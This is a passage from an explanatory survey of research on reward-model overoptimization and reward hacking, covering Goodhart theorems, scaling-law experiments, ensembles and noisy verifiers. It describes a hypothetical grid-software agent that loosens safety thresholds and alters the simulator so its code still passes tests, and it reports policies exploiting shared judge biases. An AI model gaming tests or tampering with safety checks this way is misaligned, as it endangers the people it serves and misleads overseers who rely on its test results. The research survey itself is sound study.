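where P is the new policy and Q is the starting one. For the two policies in the table, it is 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme exploit now incurs the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models of the time, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

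The team also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. The highest score was 2.24, compared with a base reward of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write that string. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for a KL divergence of more than 13, whereas the exploits in the theorem need little divergence.

Later work gives a more mixed picture. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. Their results don't contradict the earlier ones because they define "heavy" differently, as many answers scoring near the top of a scale from 0 to 1.

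All of these measurements concern the distribution of scores, which people can observe without knowing the true reward. To study errors directly, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. In the other six, all of which involved writing code, they were less likely to be correct.

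Some of those failures were large. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the drop was 16.5 points. Evidently, high scores on code can't be trusted just because scores on chat answers look normal.

A sample of errors cannot rule out a bad tail that would show up only in a larger sample. Gui and colleagues illustrate this by simulating errors from a Student's t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. The true reward was still rising at n = 512, although their theorem implies that it must eventually fall back to the average.

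### Errors that depend on quality

Reward models probably violate the assumption that errors are independent of answer quality. In the earlier example, where half the answers are good and half are bad, suppose all errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer that scores 2 is then good 67 percent of the time, but one that scores 5 is good only 1.5 percent of the time, because bad answers produce nearly all the large errors.

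Selection can do worse than choosing at random in the long run only if errors are not independent. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed but vary more for some answers than others, the true reward from best-of-n approaches that of the answers with the most variable scores as n grows. In one simulated case where stronger selection lowered the true reward, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

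According to Kwa and colleagues' theory, errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value shouldn't cause overoptimization. Experimenters have repeatedly observed it in reward models, though, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors depend on the true value.

The direction of the dependence matters as well. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the true reward and the error to be correlated. If both are normal, the fraction from the beginning of this section becomes

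(Var(true) + c) / (Var(true) + Var(error) + 2c)

where c is their covariance, which is negative if better answers tend to have lower errors. As long as the error varies less than the true reward, the fraction is positive for any possible c, so selection still helps. If the variances are 1 and 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point of proxy reward lowers the expected true reward by a quarter of a point.

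They also give a heavy-tailed example in which worse outcomes tend to have larger errors. Selection drives the true reward toward its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Developers therefore can't judge how much danger they are in from tail weight alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the true reward falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward.

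They also show how dependence might arise, using a simulated recommender system whose suggestions change what the user wants. The developers' measure underestimates how easily the system can influence the user. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the true reward had a 0.8 correlation. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure earned 986 points of user satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm.

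### Which average does the outcome fall back to?

The harm from falling back to the average depends on which outcomes the system searches. A chat model choosing among its own answers falls back to an ordinary answer, but an agent that can rearrange the world might fall back to the average of everything it could bring about, where extremal Goodhart predicts disaster.

In their March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues study the second kind of search. They ask how much information a proxy must carry about the true reward to avoid catastrophe, and they measure it in *bits*. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their main theorem is

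bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(v‖q)

Here v is the lowest expected true reward that doesn't count as a catastrophe. Roughly speaking, q is what a highly capable agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated goal. The KL factor compares two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities v and q:

KL(v‖q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

*Attainability* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over all the worlds the designers consider possible. The theorem uses the outcome with the highest attainability.

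In the toy case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. This is like splitting the outcomes at random into a billion groups, only one of which is attainable. The designers must fix the proxy before they know which group that is. The agent then produces whichever outcome in that group scores highest on the proxy.

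For the agent to have even odds of a safe outcome, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in half the groups. By the formula, this requires about 4 bits per group, or 4 billion in total. A 90 percent chance of safety requires 8.5 billion. If the proxy carries only a million bits, the outcome is safe at most 0.24 percent of the time, hardly better than with an unrelated goal. By contrast, an agent that picks its policy blindly may be safe 95 percent of the time, under the model's assumption that ignorant agents do little damage.

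Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

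The designers could forbid both tricks once they thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list. An outcome in this example is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, the designers would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of records.

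A reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 128 billion bits, which is enough for the toy case but far less than millions of terabytes. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how attainable the most attainable one is, and nobody has measured either.

### Can a proxy generalize?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that people dislike one blackout would not help predict whether they would dislike another. But reward models predict people's preferences about answers outside their training data, imperfectly but much better than chance, which would be impossible if the rewards were independent. A single short rule, such as "keep the power on", covers an astronomical number of outcomes.

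Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a partial answer. They sort outcomes into known groups and assume that all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and that rewards are independent across groups. The agent can then learn about a whole group from one example. The same formula holds, but attainability now means the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group.

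Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group 63 percent of the time, and the factor 1/attainability drops from 1,000 to 1.6. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all, the factor stays at 1,000. Marklund and colleagues argue for something close to the second case, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

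This is reasonable for narrow groups, such as records that differ by a few log entries. But people also generalize across broad groups. "The grid runs much as it did last year" describes a huge variety of records, and a capable agent could bring about one of them in almost any world the designers expect. If the designers can identify even one such group as safe, the attainability factor is close to 1 and the bound almost disappears. The groups are still independent of each other in the extended theorem, so it leaves out most of what makes learning from examples work.

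Another assumption, that what the agent can bring about is unrelated to what people value, is unrealistic. People have spent centuries making good outcomes easier to reach, for example by building power stations because they like electricity.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Designers who watch the agent and correct its objective don't need to plan for every contingency in advance, because they can supply information about situations as they arise. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this kind of continual updating.

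The theorem gives a minimum number of bits, and a proxy that meets it may still be disastrous. For example, a reward function with its sign flipped carries exactly as much information about the true reward as the original, because anyone who knows about the flip can undo it.

### Some optimization can beat none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. No matter how few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit, optimized to the right degree, does better than an agent that knows nothing.

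Suppose an agent starts by choosing at random among its plans. Just under half are worth 0.8, just under half are worth 0.4, and one in 1,000 is a disaster worth −1. The proxy scores the ordinary plans correctly but scores each disaster at 2. As in the railroad junction example, the optimizer multiplies each plan's probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimization pressure.

| Optimization pressure λ | Expected true reward |
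|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | −0.99 |

Gentle pressure mostly shifts the agent from mediocre plans to good ones. Strong pressure finds the disasters.

The theorem requires only that the agent's starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. Its proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that the first small increase in pressure must help on average. But the theorem doesn't establish where designers should stop, and the guaranteed gain could be tiny. In the example, a designer who saw improvement up to λ = 2 and pushed a little harder would lose nearly everything by λ = 5.

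### Agents judged on their actions

The theorem covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with *deontological* objectives, which score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. The theorem is therefore no direct reason to expect catastrophe from an agent that follows rules about its own conduct.

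The boundary between rewarding outcomes and rewarding actions is blurry, because an outcome may be a complete record that includes what the agent did. A reward for asking permission before changing a safety threshold would then count as a reward for outcomes. But an agent can ask, refuse or stop in almost any environment. If every record in which it does so is acceptable, those records as a group have an attainability close to 1, and the required number of bits is small.

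Something similar applies to a chat assistant if the outcome is only the text of its answer. The model can write any text, so attainability is 1 and the bound equals the KL factor. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. That may be formally true, but the bound requires very little in this case. It becomes demanding when the outcome includes what happens in the world after someone reads the answer.

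The bound is therefore no argument against Carlsmith's plan to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, though this doesn't show that rules about actions are safe. The plan still faces the nearest unblocked neighbor problem if the AI also pursues a distant result. Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the promise of very capable AI comes from pursuing such results, because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Training an agent to imitate people's actions doesn't remove the need to know how.

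The paper leaves open how far its theorem applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed parameters. Such a system doesn't explicitly search for the highest-scoring outcome during use, but it may have learned to behave as if it did. The theorem doesn't establish when that would happen.

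## Experiments that optimize against an imperfect reward model

Experimenters can train a reward model, optimize against it and see when the results get worse, without having to assume how its errors are distributed, as theorists do. But detecting small changes in quality this way would be expensive, because people would have to compare a huge number of answers at every stage of optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a neural network in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for an earlier assistant, and treated its score as the truth. Researchers call such a score the *gold reward*. The experiment had four steps:

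1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team recorded the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The team kept the rest for testing.
4. The team optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

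Nobody put errors into the proxies on purpose. They arose from limited data and small networks, as they do in ordinary training.

As optimization continued, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The team found two formulas that describe the gold reward. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero:

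best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain. The team chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them.

### The peak and the point of no gain

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero when α − βd = 0, or d = α/β, which is twice the distance at the peak. Since KL divergence is d², a policy has lost all its gain when its KL divergence is four times the value at the peak.

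Suppose a proxy's peak is at d = 2.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers drawn per question (n) | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 75% |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0% |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | −125% |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a developer who misjudges the peak somewhat loses little. Best-of-n also limits over-optimization, because with this proxy a developer would have to generate 24 million answers per question to lose all the improvement.

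Nothing slows reinforcement learning in this way, because each training step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Its curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β. The second distance is e (about 2.7) times the first, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

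Past these points, both formulas fall without limit, but nobody has followed a real policy that far. The team did test the best-of-n formula beyond the data that suggested it. They chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10), and the new results followed the curve. This accurate prediction is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

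### What changes the curve

Larger proxies were safer to optimize. In both formulas, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. The team could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a prediction loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Adding new comparisons reduced the loss more than repeating the same ones. Averaged across sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through them, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons.

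Although KL penalties are popular, Gao and colleagues found that adding one had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier. In their experiments, the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

They also calculated what would happen if developers repeatedly collected fresh judgments and trained a new reward model during optimization. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds add βd log k to the gold reward. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, ten rounds would give 3.3 times as much. This result is calculated rather than measured, but it supports Grace's point that the outcome depends on how often people can correct a system as it changes.

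### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. The best known is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses a mathematical shortcut. If training maximizes a reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales. Turned around, this means that any policy implies a reward for each answer:

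implied reward = λ × log(new probability / starting probability)

In DPO, a language model implies a reward for each answer, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a question. DPO adjusts the model until these implied rewards predict people's recorded choices, so the model serves as its own reward model.

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO, even though there is no separate reward network to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat the ones in the dataset. With each method, this win rate showed the same rise and fall as the KL divergence grew. When the KL penalty was weak,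 models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but their formula for best-of-n, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a hump than for either formula. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one, trained with IPO, declined little or not at all.

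Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the same set of comparisons. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contain one judgment for A over B and one for B over A. Under DPO's objective, a policy that gives A and B half the time each is no better than one that always gives C, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods did shift probability toward sequences outside the data.

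### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

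They derive this from a simple model. Imagine a long list of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random fraction p of the list suitable. No method can then gain more than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The limit has two parts because either the KL budget or the comparison data can run out. A policy with a KL budget of K can do roughly as well as best-of-n with e^K answers, and the best of e^K normal draws is about σ√(2K) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the question. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than picking the best of those 2pM. The team also constructed a dataset and a proxy that reach this limit to within a constant factor, and proved that the same rule holds when the judges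 make random mistakes.

Returns to data diminish quickly under this rule. If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons tenfold, from 300,000 to 3 million, raises the limit on the gain by 12 percent, from 4.2 to 4.7.

The rule also suggests that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can also double the number of answers drawn. But because nobody knows p, the rule gives only how fast K should grow, not where to stop. With 300,000 comparisons, it gives about 8,000 answers if p is 0.01 and about 800 if p is 0.001.

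To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. The √(log M) curve also fit well for the larger proxies (97 to 99 percent) and when random mistakes reversed a third of the judgments (95 to 96 percent).

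A curve based on log M without the square root did almost as well, with 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy, and the data for that proxy aren't enough to tell which curve is better. Tests on the larger proxies favored the square root. The experiment's firmest finding is that returns to data diminish sharply.

The rule describes only the height of the peak, because the theoretical limit levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM) and doesn't show how much a developer loses by optimizing past the peak. The team also found the peak in hindsight, by looking at the gold reward, which a developer with real users can't do. They selected among answers the starting model had already written and didn't train a new policy, which might produce stranger ones.

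### Accurate judges that train worse models

If small errors cause small losses, a more accurate reward model should produce a better policy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this, since proxy reward models with similar prediction losses were about equally robust to best-of-n optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data. But when Rafailov and colleagues later compared models of the same size, they found little or no relationship between how well a model's implied reward predicted people's choices and how good its summaries were.

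Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where training with a less accurate reward model gave better results than training with a more accurate one. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The gold model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on pairs of Reddit stories.

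On a fixed set of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the team used the judges to train story writers, the judges that answered immediately produced the writer with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Five of the eight gaps were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the match results. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the weaker results.

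One reasoning judge also became more accurate but less useful with further training. It agreed with the gold model 79.2 percent of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3 percent after 300, but the earlier version trained a better writer. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories measures average error on that set, which doesn't include the stories a writer produces once it has learned what the judge scores highly.

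The declines were moderate. Raychev and colleagues rated the writers with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of games. By the end of training, writers had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points with immediate judges and 130 points with reasoning judges. A writer that had fallen 130 points would still win about a third of contests against itself at its peak.

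It is less clear whether stronger systems exploit a proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the story experiment, when reasoning judges did the training, the largest writer peaked around step 130 of about 460, a medium one around step 320 and the two smallest near the end. The findings may be compatible, since one team measured KL divergence and the other counted training steps, and a larger model might reach the same divergence in fewer steps. The first experiment tested only two policy sizes and the second only four, so neither is a good basis for predicting what a far more capable system would do.

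### Using several reward models at once

An obvious remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with five proxies that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

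- take the average
- take the lowest score
- take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement

Suppose the five models score a bad answer 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and all score a better one 0.35. Ranking the answers by average score puts the bad one first, 0.38 to 0.35, because one model scores it far too high. Ranking them by lowest score puts the better one first, 0.35 to 0.2.

With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, the gold reward under best-of-n never declined, even at n = 12,500 and with a quarter of the training judgments reversed. With the average, it did decline when trained on those noisy judgments. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

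Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human judgments. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built reward models from them. Combining reward models built from different language models worked better than combining ones built from the same language model, which differed only in their final training. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, the win rate against the starting model was 85.3 percent with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five built from the same language model, and 90 percent with five built from different ones.

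But some errors were common to all five, and taking the average or even the lowest of their scores can't correct those. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half. In the human data, only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but when the goal was factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

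Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this limit with a formula. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 60 percent of a single judge's. Averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5 percent, because averaging doesn't remove the error that the judges share.

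They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives lists an extra point, the scores are the same as if lists really were worth one point more. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, so judges may agree closely on a very bad answer. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution.

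In the main test of this kind, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Using five judges instead of one greatly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answer, but it raised the share of correct choices by only about 3 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers.

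Two other papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that optimizing the average of unbiased reward models gives a result that approaches the best possible one as the number of models grows, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of that number. Flaws that the reward models share limit this improvement. In an experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a model learned to solve mathematics problems from the average verdict of four language models, including itself. Its accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the average verdict continued to rise.

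Ensembles therefore help against accidental errors, which differ from one reward model to the next. They offer little protection if the people who supply the judgments, or the networks that learn from them, all share the same bias.

### When the gold model is wrong

The gold model in these experiments is a neural network with its own flaws. Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-n chose, using a proxy with 12 million parameters, for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

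| Answers drawn | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels or clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. The policy that drew 30,000 answers got a higher gold score on this riddle than the one that drew ten.

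Such errors in the gold model matter most when the proxy shares them. If both models score lists too highly, the gold score won't fall as a policy fills its answers with them. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they evaluated the same policies with two other models. A larger reward model trained on the same human data as the proxy showed less overoptimization than a separate language model that was not trained on those data. A similar problem may explain some of the success of ensembles in Coste and colleagues' experiments, because their proxies were trained to judge quality only from the gold model's choices.

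Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a second judge, a larger model from the same family. It preferred the stories from the immediate judges' writers in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. In one pairing that the gold model rated highly, 94 percent of the writer's stories began with the same line. People who read more than a few of them would probably have rated them lower. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. For the question of fragile values, that gap matters at least as much as the one they measured.

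### Smooth averages and rare disasters

Within the range tested, optimizing a somewhat wrong reward model did not cause sudden collapse. The gold reward usually improved at first, its later decline was gradual, and better proxies shifted the peak predictably. This is evidence against the idea that any error in a learned specification is fatal as soon as a system optimizes for that specification.

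However, these smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the riddle alone, the gold reward jumped up and down. An average can also hide rare disasters. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, and the gold model scored it ten standard deviations below normal, the average would fall by only a thousandth of a standard deviation, far too little to see on any of these curves.

The search may also miss rare errors. Even with n = 60,000, the one-in-a-million error described earlier would turn up for only about 6 percent of questions. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions, so they would have had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it.

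The tasks ruled out catastrophe because the models only wrote summaries, stories and replies to instructions, and the worst result was a bad piece of text that a computer scored. A policy that loses all its gains is only back at the level of the starting model, whereas the power-grid agent described earlier could cause much larger losses.

Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to fail for some future systems. The models they tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the trends might not hold for models that could do so.

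## Experiments that deliberately alter the reward

The errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies arose by accident. Other researchers start with a correct reward and add a known error, so they can compare different kinds of error in otherwise identical training runs.

Most of these experiments use tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In a popular training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each answer competes with the others to the same question:

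advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The experimenters make the checker accept some wrong answers (*false positives*), reject some right ones (*false negatives*), or both.

### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the rewards, rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones. Before training, the model solved about 5 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Its score peaked at 75.9 percent with correct rewards and at 72.0 percent with rewards reversed on 40 percent of the training problems, but training failed when the share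 reached 50 percent.

By the usual measures, reversing 40 percent of the rewards is a huge error. The average error is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst-case error is the largest possible. It does little damage because random errors largely cancel out. If the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, then

average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

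With 40 percent reversed, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2 × true reward, so on average the error is one of the neutral changes described earlier.

The factor 1 − a − b is known as Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO in which the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. If J is zero, the model learns nothing. If J is negative, it gets steadily worse. The team saw the same change of direction at J = 0 when they trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs.

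Errors can do more harm in real training than the formula predicts. When Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on only 30 percent of questions, the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 fell to zero, although J was still 0.4. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes other exceptions. In one study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, the score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker.

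### Gains that the reward did not teach

Some of this tolerance may come from abilities the model already had. Lv and colleagues tested this by ignoring the answers and rewarding 40 phrases, such as "first, I need to", at 0.025 points each, with a penalty for repetition. Qwen's score on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2 percent, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. In one example, it did this after finding the right answer.

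In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
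| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models gained little from the meaningless rewards, or got worse. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. On that test, training with rewards not based on the correct answer changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

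Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Those solutions were right 61 percent of the time, and the others about a third of the time or less. Training with the meaningless rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90 percent or more. A prompt had a similar effect. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

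Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to *clipping*, a rule that removes the training incentive to change the probability of a piece of text by more than a set proportion at a time. If the limit is 20 percent, the incentive to raise a probability of 0.1 ends at 0.12, but a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit would be 1.08. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen behaviors the model already favors. Without clipping, the gains depended on chance.

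Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how evenly a model spreads its choices. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorized answers. Some evidence suggests that Qwen's training data included the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that anyone claiming training improved a model's reasoning should at least show a larger gain than a good prompt achieves without training. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question.

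Whichever explanation is right, these gains don't show that training can recover the right values from a bad specification. A reward decided by coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the skill must have come from somewhere else. The same training could strengthen a concern for people's interests only if the model already had one, and it might strengthen some other habit instead.

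### Wrong answer keys

Some of the answers treated as wrong in Shao and colleagues' experiment were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a sample of 20 and found eight correct, because some problems have several valid answers and the original checker missed equivalent forms. They then used GPT-5 Pro and a second model to check the whole set, removed the 16.4 percent they identified as correct, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It finished 9 points below the same model trained on correct answers, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

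The average damage across several tests grew gradually with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10 percent were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. Zhu and Kang also trained a model with an answer key of random whole numbers, and it ended up 7 to 28 points below where it had started.

They also studied accidental human mistakes. In a sample of 600 exercises in writing database queries, they found and corrected errors in 372. Five models were 5 to 12 percent less accurate when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one.

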